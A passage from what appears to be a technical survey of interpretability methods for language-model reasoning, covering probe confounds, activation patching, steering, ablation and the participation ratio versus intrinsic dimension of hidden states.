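Researchers can also match the classes on a confound, but this leaves fewer examples and controls only for what they match. When Nabi paired reasoning and factual questions of nearly equal length, only 20 examples remained. Adding two more datasets and matching lengths in bins of ten tokens gave 400 examples and reduced the accuracy of predicting the class from length alone to 0.65. A classifier that used only word counts still reached 0.96 (16 errors), compared with 0.9975 (one error) for the probe, so the words alone could account for nearly all of the probe's success.

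Position is the easiest property to match when comparing reasoning steps. Subhnil and colleagues compared the step at which a trace becomes unrecoverable with other steps at a similar relative position in the same trace. In the 8B model, their correctness probe scored that step lower than the others. They found no difference in the 4B model, for which they had about a tenth as many traces.

The closest match is a pair of steps that differ only in the property of interest. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) creates such steps to study how models respond to errors, by swapping operators or adding one to a number while keeping the length and sentence structure. For example, "16 − 3 = 13" might become "16 − 3 = 14". Word counts would help little in telling a correct result from one that is too large by one, so a probe that did this on new numbers would have to use the relation between them. However,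 the model was unlikely to write the altered step, so the probe might be detecting surprising text. Ruling this out would require a control with unlikely but correct steps.

Finally, the test data can come from a source or format that is missing from the training data. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for the intent behind a prompt on 28 datasets, tested them on a 29th, and repeated this with each dataset left out in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 to 0.30 across the left-out datasets, but 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation mixes all the datasets in every fold, so its small spread doesn't show how well the probe will do on a new dataset. For step vectors, the equivalent is to train on numbered steps and test on free paragraphs, the kind of change that hurt Sun and colleagues' correctness probe most.

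A probe can perform poorly on a new format because the direction it learned does not carry over, or because that direction still ranks the steps correctly but all the scores have shifted past a fixed cut-off. *Latent Undertow* used a fixed cut-off, which is realistic for a probe in use but does not distinguish the two causes. Reporting AUROC as well would separate them, since a uniform shift leaves it unchanged.

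## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can pass every test for confounds and still detect something that the model never uses. The probe is an outside reader attached to one layer. The model's own readers are the later layers, and they may take nothing from the direction the probe relies on. Suppose a hidden state has two columns, and the rest of the model computes its answer from column 1 alone. If column 2 holds a copy of the label, a probe will score perfectly on it, yet changing column 2 leaves the answer as it was. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give the general condition. If a later layer reads the state h through a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

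W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

In Janet's problem, a probe may detect subtraction at the end of step 1, but the model may use only the result, 13, and not the trace of the operation. Researchers check by changing the hidden state and observing the output. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) treats this as the decisive test. Its probes predicted with an AUROC close to 1 whether an AI agent would ask a question or act, but for one family of models, a classifier that used only the prompt's content reached 0.93 to 0.99.

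### Patching, steering and ablation on one problem

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. With the set-up of Mehrafarin and colleagues, Janet's problem would go as follows:

1. Ask the model to reason step by step, and save the hidden states of the tokens it writes.
2. Ask the same question again, but demand only the final number. The model usually gets this wrong.
3. In the second run, at the last token of the prompt, overwrite the state after layer 17 with the one that the first run had at the word "eats" after layer 17.
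4. Let the higher layers continue from there, and check whether the answer is 18.

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the state during generation, h ← h + αv, where α sets the strength. For example, v could be the average state just before a final answer minus the average state just before a new step, and adding it might make the model finish Janet's problem sooner. Ablation removes a direction u of length 1 by subtracting the state's component along it, h ← h − (h · u)u. The researcher then checks whether the model can still reach 18.

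All three interventions can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the information under study. A random vector of the same length shows how much a disturbance of that size changes the answer. A patch from an unrelated problem, such as one about trains, shows the effect of an ordinary state that lacks Janet's numbers. Someone also has to read the outputs, because a model that only repeats one symbol would fail to answer 18 as well.

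A probe's weights are often a poor direction for steering. Suppose column 1 is the label plus some noise, and column 2 is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts column 2 from column 1, although the classes differ only in column 1. Steering along the probe's weights would therefore change column 2, which has nothing to do with the label. For their own probes, Mehrafarin and Konstas found a median cosine similarity of only 0.30 (LLaMA) and 0.23 (Qwen) between the weights and the direction in which the states varied with the probe's score. That direction was nearly the same as the difference between the class means.

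### Moving one state into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and colleagues patched every generated token's state, at about half of the layers, into the direct-answer run. At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the GSM8K questions with LLaMA 3.1 8B and 99.7% with Qwen 2.5 7B. But a trace of 170 tokens and 16 layers allows about 2,700 attempts per question, so the success rate per patch is more informative. For LLaMA, it ranged from 18.2% to 32.7% depending on the layer, compared with 8.7% accuracy without a patch.

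They also took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time. So most of the successes, though not all, depended on the content of the state.

It is less clear what that content is. The second run still contains the whole question, and the model can keep writing after the patch. When it wrote out full steps, 62.5% of the patches succeeded, against 10.8% when it gave only an answer. States from verbs did better than states from the numbers that go into a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%), and states from the first quarter of the trace did better than those from the last. In one example, a state taken at the word "splitting" made the output begin "splitting the check means". The patch may deliver a stored solution, but these results fit at least as well with the patch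 switching the model from answering at once to working through the problem. Patching in a state from another question's trace would help distinguish these explanations.

On the 25 tasks of Mehrafarin and Konstas, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's recovered the answer when patched. Without any patch, the models' accuracy was 46% and 52%, respectively, so the typical patch hurt performance. The share of successful states exceeded the direct-answer accuracy only on GSM8K and a second multi-step arithmetic task.

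They then built a direction for each question by averaging the states that had recovered the answer and subtracting half the average of those that had failed. Before the model answered, they rotated the last state of the direct prompt to point in that direction, keeping its length. Accuracy rose to 85% for LLaMA and 86% for Qwen, above the 69% and 77% reached with written reasoning. Rotating towards the average failed state cut accuracy to 9% and 16%.

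The method needs the correct answer in advance, because the researchers sorted the states by whether they led to it. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, using the average of the states that led to wrong answers cut LLaMA's accuracy from 64% to 5%, far below guessing. That direction may encode the wrong answer as strongly as the other direction encodes the right one, or it may produce unreadable outputs, which count as wrong. The experiment shows that a single state can determine the answer, but not that the model had worked the answer out.

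It also offers an indirect test of the probe that predicts which states will recover the answer. A probe that works on new questions must rely on something the questions share. Averaging the directions over a whole task keeps the shared part, but rotating towards this average left accuracy at 46% and 50%, no better than without the rotation. The test is imperfect because the average is not the probe's own direction, but the shared feature that lets the probe identify helpful states doesn't seem to be what makes them help.

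### Steering along the steps

Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct while it was writing its steps. They averaged the model's states before each step over correct GSM8K solutions, and when the states in a new solution moved too far from this average path, they pushed them back toward it. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems that took six steps and from 67.7% to 75.4% on those that took seven, but hardly changed on shorter ones. The percentages fit groups of 171 and 65 problems, so the gains would be 13 and 5 more correct answers. Sun and colleagues compared the steered runs with unsteered ones, not with random pushes of the same size, so the benefit of this particular path is unproven.

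The evidence from controlling length is more convincing. The steering vector was the difference between states just before the final answer and states just before a step. Adding it shortened the reasoning and subtracting it lengthened it, fairly smoothly, and accuracy changed by only about one point up to a strength of 0.4. Above 0.8, the model repeated its steps in loops, so the extra length was not extra reasoning. Later layers evidently respond to something along this direction in a way that affects whether the model stops. But the direction separates finished from unfinished solutions, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the step count that the probes recovered.

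A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information it reads, because the probe only needs to predict failure. Adding a sentence about double-checking before every final answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 points, while adding it only when a correctness probe predicted failure lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

### What a change in the output can establish

When an intervention changes the answer, the later layers have responded to the state that the researcher made. Whether they respond to the same thing in an ordinary run depends on how closely that state resembles ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues construct a small case in which it doesn't. Class A has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

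max(0, column 1 + column 2 − column 3 − column 4)

which is 0 for all four. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output jumps to 0.5. In their network this is enough to flip the decision to A, through a unit that is silent in every natural run.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a related illusion that arises when researchers patch only one direction of a state. Suppose column 1 differs between two runs but no later layer reads it, while a later layer reads column 2, which is always 0. Copying the whole state (1, 0) over (0, 0) has no effect. Copying only the part along the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5), so column 2 becomes active and the answer may change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from the earlier paper in which patching such a direction reduced the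 model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole output raised it by 8%. An effect much larger than that of the whole state is therefore a warning sign. The length of the edit doesn't help detect the illusion, because the edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two states.

Researchers can also measure how far a patched state lies from ordinary ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger in directions where ordinary states vary little. By default it flags distances above 2. But in d dimensions even an ordinary state typically lies about √d from the mean, or about 60 for a state of 3,584 numbers. A sensible cut-off therefore has to be based on the distances measured for ordinary states.

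Patching a whole state from a real run avoids part of this problem. The state for "eats" occurs naturally, but not at the end of a prompt that requires a number.

### Attempts to correct wrong traces

Yuan and colleagues tried to use the signal from their probe, which predicted wrong answers well, to correct those answers. They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their main evidence is a patching experiment on problems that a model solved only some of the time. They put hidden states from a correct trace into a new generation, and the table shows the accuracy after patching.

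| Change to the hidden states | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from the correct trace | 35% | 33% |
| Blend in 30% of the correct states | 52% | 20% |
| Blend in 50% of the correct states | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, strength 2 | 61% | 47% |

The 0% that Yuan and colleagues emphasise appears in one cell, for a half-and-half blend in the smaller model. Full replacement used more of the correct trace but did much less damage, which suggests that blending itself causes the damage. Two traces of the same problem have different words at the same position, so a state halfway between them may not correspond to any text.

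A patch that makes the output incoherent can't show that the model doesn't use the error signal, because a model that can no longer write sentences will fail whether or not it uses the signal. A fair test would keep the output readable and confirm that the patch lowered the probe's error score before checking the answers. It would also need a control that patches states from one correct trace into another. If accuracy collapsed in the control too, the cause would be the patching itself rather than the loss of the error signal.

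The figures in the table are all multiples of 1/23 for the smaller model and 1/15 for the larger, so the experiment may have used as few as 23 and 15 problems. If so, the rise from 33% to 47% is a difference of two problems, which is too few to support a claim in either direction.

Yuan and colleagues also steered along the probe's weight vector during generation, which changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points. That vector may not match the difference between right and wrong traces. Their formula multiplies the state's component along the vector by 1 − α, so the highest strength, 8, reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. Their two other attempts did not change the hidden states. In one, they chose the trace with the lowest error score out of twelve, which tests how well the probe ranks traces of the same problem. This gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 56%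 for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. In the other, they asked for a second try only on answers known to be wrong. This gained one point, so the gain was limited by the model's ability to revise its work.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* has a better-controlled null result for its probes of Gemma's three reactions to an altered step. Across 11,556 generations, adding a probe direction at layer 21 and elsewhere didn't change the reaction, and four random directions did no better or worse. None of the 726 cases where Gemma ignored the error changed. Adding eight directions at once at the greatest strength changed 14 of the 57 cases where it followed the error (25%, confidence interval 15% to 37%). This was the best result among 66 combinations of directions and strengths, so it probably overstates the effect.

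### Why a failed intervention proves little

Models often have more than one way to compute an answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) that adds 0.5 to the model's score for the right next token. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, because changes in other components make up for the other 0.3.

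Researchers had usually pictured backups that switch on when something fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are at work all along. In their account, a component's contribution to the answer is

contribution = own part + γ × λ

where λ is the strength of the upstream signal, 1 in the normal run and 0 when the signal is gone. If γ is −0.3 and the component's own part is 0, it normally pulls the score down by 0.3. Removing the upstream signal ends that pull, which turns a loss of 0.5 into a loss of 0.2. On a true-or-false task in four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined followed such a line, and 52 of those pulled against the signal.

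Ablating one component at a time can miss components that matter. GPT-2 small has eight known backup heads for one well-studied task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that the damage from removing each head alone barely distinguished the backup heads from other heads (AUROC 0.60), while scoring heads after removing the three main ones identified them well (AUROC 0.94).

The size of an ablation also depends on the method. Suppose a component has the value 3 in addition steps and 1 in subtraction steps. Setting it to the midpoint, 2, removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 gives the model an exaggerated subtraction signal at every step, because 0 is twice as far from the midpoint as the value in a real subtraction step.

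The model can also fall back on the written question. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Gemma ignored an altered step in 94.5% of the GSM8K continuations and followed it into a wrong answer in 3.9%. On harder arithmetic, it followed altered numbers 64.5% of the time. Ignoring "16 − 3 = 14" doesn't show that the model made no use of the original 13, since it can redo an easy subtraction from the numbers in the question.

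A null result supports only the claim that one change, at certain layers and strengths, didn't alter the output. To conclude that the model doesn't use the information, researchers would also have to show that a newly trained probe can no longer recover it, that the sample was large enough to reveal an effect, and that the model had no other route to the same output.

### Patterns in latent reasoning models

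Latent reasoning models pass hidden states forward instead of written steps, so researchers have no text to consult and may read meaning into those states. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained two such designs, Coconut and CODI, on top of GPT-2 small. They compared them with controls, including one that replaces the recycled hidden states with fixed learned tokens.

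Earlier work on Coconut described a kind of search on graph problems, in which the model's probabilities spread over several branches and then narrowed to the correct path. The control without recycling showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, researchers decoded intermediate results from CODI's hidden states, but the same control yielded such results more often than CODI did.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent steps. Coconut's accuracy on the graph problems went from 98.0% to 97.8%, so it did not need the states that had appeared to show the search. On GSM8K, removing the steps cut Coconut's accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, but raised the accuracy of a variant trained with a disturbed schedule from 30.8% to 39.1%.

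Even dispensable states can influence a model's answers. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each latent state to which the model's loss was most sensitive, and compared them with an equal number of random directions. On the graph problems, deleting the sensitive directions left accuracy intact, but strongly amplifying them changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random ones. On arithmetic, deleting the sensitive directions hurt every model, while deleting random ones did almost nothing. Amplifying either set changed arithmetic answers about equally often, so only the deletion test showed that the models rely on the sensitive directions in particular.

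## The participation ratio and how it differs from intrinsic dimension

Probes and interventions deal with particular directions in the hidden states. The participation ratio (PR) uses no labels and summarises how evenly the states spread over all their directions. It is a different quantity from intrinsic dimension, although researchers often report it as the "intrinsic dimensionality" of the states, and either of the two can be much larger than the other.

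### Definition and bounds

Let C be the covariance matrix of a table of step vectors, and let λ₁, …, λ_d be its eigenvalues, which are the variances along the principal components. Then

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) = tr(C)² / tr(C²)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. The eigenvalues of C² are the squares of those of C, which gives the second form. Because C is symmetric, tr(C²) is also the sum of the squares of all its entries, so a program can find the PR without computing eigenvalues. For the introduction's four-row table, whose covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), this gives 10²/(25 + 16 + 16 + 25) = 1.22.

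The PR is never below 1. The square of the eigenvalues' sum equals the sum of their squares plus cross products, which can't be negative because a covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The numerator is therefore at least as large as the denominator, and the two are equal only if exactly one eigenvalue is nonzero.

The upper limit is the rank r, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. If these have mean m and variance s², they add up to rm and their squares add up to r(m² + s²), so

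PR = (rm)² / [r(m² + s²)] = r / (1 + s²/m²)

The PR equals the rank if the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, and is smaller otherwise. For that table's eigenvalues, 9 and 1, the rank r is 2, the mean m is 5 and the variance s² is 16, so the formula again gives 2/(1 + 16/25) = 2/1.64 = 1.22.

The PR is also the reciprocal of a probability. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share p of the total variance, and PR = 1/(p₁² + … + p_d²). The denominator is the chance of picking the same direction twice in two independent random draws, where each direction's probability equals its share. With k equal shares, that chance is 1/k, so the PR is k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the PR as a softer count than the rank. Adding one tiny eigenvalue to a set of equal ones raises the rank by 1 but hardly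 changes the PR.

### What changes the value

Rotating the data doesn't change the PR because it doesn't change the eigenvalues. Multiplying every entry in the table by the same number doesn't change the PR either, because the factor cancels. The PR therefore doesn't measure how far apart the points are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models write metaphors on twelve topics and turned each response into a vector with a text-embedding model. A model's metaphors about time were more alike than its metaphors on any other topic, yet they had the highest PR because the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

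Rescaling a single column changes the PR. Two uncorrelated columns with variance 1 have a PR of 2, but tripling the entries of one makes the variances 9 and 1, and the PR drops to 1.22. Standardising the columns, as researchers do before training a probe, therefore usually changes the PR. A linear probe without a penalty on its weights can divide the weight of the tripled column by three, so it predicts the labels as well as before even though the PR has dropped.

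The PR also depends on whether the data are centred. A covariance matrix uses deviations from the mean, but some analyses use the raw entries. Suppose ten uncorrelated columns each have variance 1, so that the PR is 10, and the average row lies 5 units from the origin. Without centring, the mean adds 25 to the eigenvalue along its direction. The eigenvalues become 26 and nine 1s, and the PR falls to 35²/685, or 1.79. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise obtained smaller values without centring, because the shared mean direction dominated the spectrum.

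Some researchers also divide the PR by the number of eigenvalues, so a value of 0.05 can mean 5 directions out of 100 or 50 out of 1,000.

### From vibrating atoms to hidden states

Physicists first used the participation ratio to count the atoms taking part in a vibration. Bell and Dean (1970) applied it to glass, where some vibrations involve the whole material and others stay in one small region. The squared movements of the atoms replace the eigenvalues in the formula, so a vibration that 1,000 atoms share equally scores 1,000 and a vibration of a single atom scores 1. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) mentions a similar use for waves trapped in one place by disorder in a material. It also gives an advantage of the PR over counting principal components, that the PR needs no arbitrary threshold such as 95% of the variance.

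Neuroscientists applied the PR to principal components instead of atoms. Gao and colleagues (2017) used it to measure the dimensionality of the joint activity of many neurons. Chun and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from that work that if the PR is about *k*, the *k* largest components typically hold 70% to 80% of the variance. In language models, researchers often compute the PR layer by layer. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer models with 768 numbers in each hidden state. The PR fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last layer.

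Some papers apply the same formula to other quantities and still call the result the participation ratio. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses the absolute values of the coordinates of one vector, and *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) uses the energy of the activations inside feed-forward layers. A PR of coordinates depends on the choice of axes, so it isn't comparable with a PR of covariance eigenvalues. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a PR of 1, but rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has a PR of 2.

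### Other ways to count directions

The simplest alternative is the rank, which counts a direction even if the data barely vary along it. Another is the number of principal components that together reach 90% of the variance. A third, the effective rank, is based on the entropy of the shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Like the PR, the effective rank equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. It is never smaller than the PR, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. Weighting each direction by its share p of the variance gives ln(Σ p²) ≥ Σ p ln p. Negating both sides and exponentiating gives PR ≤ effective rank.

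The table compares the four counts on three invented spectra. The last is for a dataset with 3,584 columns, and its eigenvalues shrink steadily by a factor of 2.72 every 50 components.

| Eigenvalues | Rank | Components for 90% of variance | Effective rank | PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hundred of size 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| One hundred of size 1, and one of size 100 | 101 | 81 | 20 | 3.96 |
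| Steady decay | 3,584 | 116 | 136 | 100 |

When the eigenvalues decay steadily, every measure except the rank gives a similar value. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) notes that the PR of a smooth spectrum identifies the scale on which the eigenvalues decay. Here the PR is twice the decay scale of 50 components.

A single outlier breaks this agreement. One hundred eigenvalues of 1 give a PR of 100, but adding one eigenvalue of 100 lowers it to (100 + 100)²/(100 + 100²) = 40,000/10,100, or 3.96, even though all the original directions remain. Because the formula squares the eigenvalues, the new one contributes 99% of the denominator but only half of the variance. The rule of thumb from neuroscience also fails here, since the four largest components hold 51.5% of the variance. With an added eigenvalue of 1,000, the PR would be 1.21.

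Real spectra often lie between these cases. For the metaphors Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the PR of all the responses to a topic averaged 13.8, but explaining 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components. Many small eigenvalues together account for a considerable share of the variance but add little to the sum of squared eigenvalues. A report that hidden states vary along "14 dimensions" therefore needs to name the measure.

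### Very large coordinates in transformers

Transformers produce outliers of this kind. Typically, fewer than ten values in the hidden states are orders of magnitude larger than the rest, as *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) summarises. These massive activations often occur on the first token, a full stop or a line break. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), they appear in fixed coordinates and have nearly constant values.

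Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved how strongly one such token shapes the spectrum. Stack the states of a text's tokens without centring. Let M be the squared length of the first token's state and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Along the direction of the first state, the squared projections add up to M plus some fraction of R. The largest eigenvalue can't be smaller than this, so its share of the total is at least M/(M + R). Since the PR is at most 1 divided by the square of the largest share,

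PR ≤ (1 + R/M)²

If a text has 200 tokens and the first state is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the PR is at most 1.0004. Centring barely helps, because subtracting the mean removes only 1/200 of the first state.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed the effect in six models on GSM8K questions. The norm of the first token's state grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 at the same layers where the entropy of the spectrum dropped sharply. To test the cause in LLaMA3 8B, they removed the first feed-forward layer's update to that token. The entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

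A table of step vectors usually leaves out the first token, but it can still include full stops and line breaks, which can distort the participation ratio (PR). Suppose each step vector is the state of the step's last token, with 100 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1 and an extra coordinate that is 100 on line breaks and 0 on full stops. If all steps end in a line break, the extra coordinate is constant, centring removes it, and the PR is 100. If half of them do, the extra coordinate has a variance of 2,500 and the PR is 1.08. If only one step in a hundred does, the PR is still only 4. In these mixed cases, the PR would mostly reflect the punctuation of the trace. Averaging each step over 20 tokens would reduce the extra coordinate's value on steps that end in a line break from 100 to 5. If the other coordinates kept their variance, this would raise the PR in the half-and-half case from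 1.08 to 81.

How much this matters depends on the model and on the tokens in the table. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, one or two components were enough to explain 50% to 90% of the variance there. Llama-3-8B, whose largest values were 30 to 40, needed hundreds of components at every depth. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found enormous first-token states in a model of the same name, so the two analyses probably used different tokens.

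*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta et al., 2026) tests whether outlier coordinates distort comparisons between models. Its main profiles use the last layer of eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five held about 19%. Limiting the values of those five to within three standard deviations of their mean did not change the ranking of the models by participation ratio.

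This is reassuring about rare spikes, but the test would miss the line-break coordinate. If half the values are 0 and half are 100, every value lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so the limit would not change any of them. Chakraborty and colleagues found that nearly all the variance in the middle layers, where researchers often place probes, lay along a single direction in every model.

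### Intrinsic dimension and how to estimate it

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the data lie on. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and a sheet has intrinsic dimension 2, no matter how they bend through the surrounding space. Smooth, reversible transformations, such as rescaling columns, don't change it.

Estimators use the fact that the number of points within a small distance grows at a rate that depends on the dimension. On a curve, doubling the distance doubles the number of points, and on a sheet it quadruples it. TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Let n be the intrinsic dimension, and suppose that the points around a given point are independent and have constant density. A ball of radius r around that point has a volume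 proportional to rⁿ. As the ball grows, it gains some volume E₁ before it reaches the first neighbour and a further volume E₂ before it reaches the second. These are independent random amounts with the same exponential distribution, and

(r₂/r₁)ⁿ = (E₁ + E₂)/E₁

The right-hand side exceeds a number s when E₂ is more than s − 1 times E₁, which happens with probability 1/s. Setting s = cⁿ gives

probability that r₂/r₁ is greater than c = 1/cⁿ

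The density cancels out, so the distribution of r₂/r₁ depends only on the dimension n. On a curve, the second-nearest neighbour is more than twice as far away as the nearest in half of cases, but in ten dimensions this happens in one case in 1,024. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is 1/n, so the reciprocal of its average over all points estimates n. Facco and colleagues instead fit a line to the distribution of the ratios, which has slope n.

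Levina and Bickel (2004) had earlier used k neighbours. Given the distance r_k to the k-th neighbour, the k − 1 closer ones are spread evenly over the volume of the ball. Each (r_j/r_k)ⁿ is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm of such a number averages 1. So n times the average of ln(r_k/r_j) should be about 1, which gives

n ≈ (k − 1) / [ln(r_k/r₁) + … + ln(r_k/r_{k−1})]

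With k = 2, this uses the same ratio as TwoNN, one point at a time. A larger k reduces random error but requires the density to be constant over a wider region.

Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, tested TwoNN on 2,000 points from flat surfaces of known dimension. For dimensions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, it gave 0.98, 1.94, 2.99, 5.03 and 7.50, so it was accurate up to about 5 but too low at 8. Noise raises the estimate. For a two-dimensional torus (the surface of a ring), the estimate rose from 1.98 to 2.87 as the noise's standard deviation increased from 0.001 to 0.03.

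### Why neither number limits the other

Both the PR and the intrinsic dimension are at most the rank, but neither is a bound on the other. A curve shows that the PR can be far too high. Draw t at random between 0 and 2π, and give each point 2m coordinates:

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos mt, sin mt)

The single number t locates every point on the curve, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Over a full turn, each coordinate averages 0, its square averages 1/2, and the product of any two different coordinates averages 0. The covariance matrix therefore has 1/2 in every diagonal position and 0 elsewhere, so it has 2m equal eigenvalues and the PR is 2m. With m = 50, the PR is 100. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the PR approximates the data by an ellipsoid and so can greatly overestimate the dimension of a strongly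 curved surface.

Neural networks can produce points on such curves. Kam and colleagues study networks that add numbers modulo a prime p. The exact solutions place the p numbers at equally spaced points on a curve of this type, possibly with some frequencies missing. The TwoNN estimate is undefined on these points because each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every ratio r₂/r₁ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Adding a little noise gives an estimate, but it depends on the amount of noise. For 47 points on a circle, it was 65 with noise of 0.001, 6.5 with 0.01 and 1.76 with 0.1. Any test of TwoNN on the curve must therefore draw t at random.

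The PR can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension, even without curvature. A normal distribution in ten dimensions with variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other nine has an intrinsic dimension of 10, because locating a point takes ten coordinates. Its PR is (100 + 9)²/(100² + 9) = 11,881/10,009, or about 1.19. The first direction holds 92% of the variance, but any of the other nine could encode a label that a probe reads without error.

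If the PR of a set of step vectors is far above their TwoNN estimate, the points may lie on a curved surface, and if it is far below, the variances may be very uneven. Noise can distort this comparison, and so can a small sample, which biases the PR downwards.

### The number of parameters needed to learn a task

A third quantity with the same name concerns training. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, ask how many adjustable parameters a model needs to learn a task from solutions written in a given style. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction:

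W = W₀ + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a small r leaves few numbers to train. Prasad and colleagues varied r and which matrices were corrected, trained the model with each setting, and recorded the smallest number of trained parameters that reached a fixed training accuracy. They did this for 14 styles of solution to GSM8K problems, using two Gemma-3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. The table shows five of the styles for the larger model, which had to reach 63% training accuracy. The last column combines six tests of arithmetic word problems.

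| Style of the training solutions | Parameters needed (millions) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program that a computer runs | 1.49 | 46.2% |
| Free-form reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.05 | 42.0% |
| Explanation of one or two sentences | 3.92 | 32.6% |
| Bare equations | 533 | 22.1% |
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2% |

The last parameter count exceeds the size of the model because a full-rank correction stores two matrices for every one it adjusts. Across all 14 styles, the rank correlation between needing fewer parameters and scoring higher on the tests was 0.93 for the larger model and 0.75 for the smaller. Solution length predicted accuracy much less well (0.31 and 0.24). Replacing half the short explanations with ones that led to wrong answers raised the parameter count from 3.92 million to 2,730 million and lowered accuracy by 12 points.

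Prasad and colleagues found that written steps did not always help. On puzzles about rotating cubes, continuing number sequences and counting rectangles, training on answers alone needed the fewest parameters (0.40 million) and gave the best accuracy, although they compared only four styles on these tasks.

The correlation is somewhat expected, because a style that is hard for a model to fit even with many parameters is likely to do badly on new problems too. The measure also takes a lot of compute, since the larger model needed 30 training runs for each style.

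None of these figures describes hidden states. Prasad and colleagues distinguish their measure from the dimension of the surface that data lie on. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) contrasts their measure with an effective dimension that requires no training and is computed from the covariance of the hidden states in a single trace. A style of reasoning could therefore be easy to learn by Prasad and colleagues' measure and still produce step vectors that spread over many directions.

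## Estimating the participation ratio from few, correlated steps

The participation ratio (PR) of a table of step vectors is an estimate, because the table holds only some of the steps the model could write. A small number of rows lowers the estimate, and variation between individual tokens raises it. Steps from the same trace carry less information than the same number of unrelated steps. Each of these effects can be larger than the differences researchers want to measure.

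### Why small tables give low values

After centring, N rows span at most N − 1 directions, so 50 steps can't give a PR above 49. The estimate falls short well before it reaches this limit. Chun and colleagues found that, on average,

1/measured PR ≈ 1/N + 1/d + 1/true PR

where d is the number of columns. They had brain recordings in mind, in which the columns are a sample too, since an experiment reaches only some of the neurons. Researchers can read every coordinate of a hidden state, and with several thousand coordinates 1/d is tiny. If the true PR is 50, then 200 steps give about 40 and 50 steps give about 25. If the true PR is 500, then 50 steps give about 45, so a tenfold difference in dimension shrinks to less than twofold.

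The 1/N term comes from pairing rows with themselves. Let x_i be row i minus the mean. The PR equals the square of the summed squared lengths of the rows, divided by the sum of (x_i · x_j)² over all N² pairs of rows. Suppose that every row has squared length L. For two unrelated rows, (x_i · x_j)² averages L²/true PR. For a row paired with itself, it is L². Therefore

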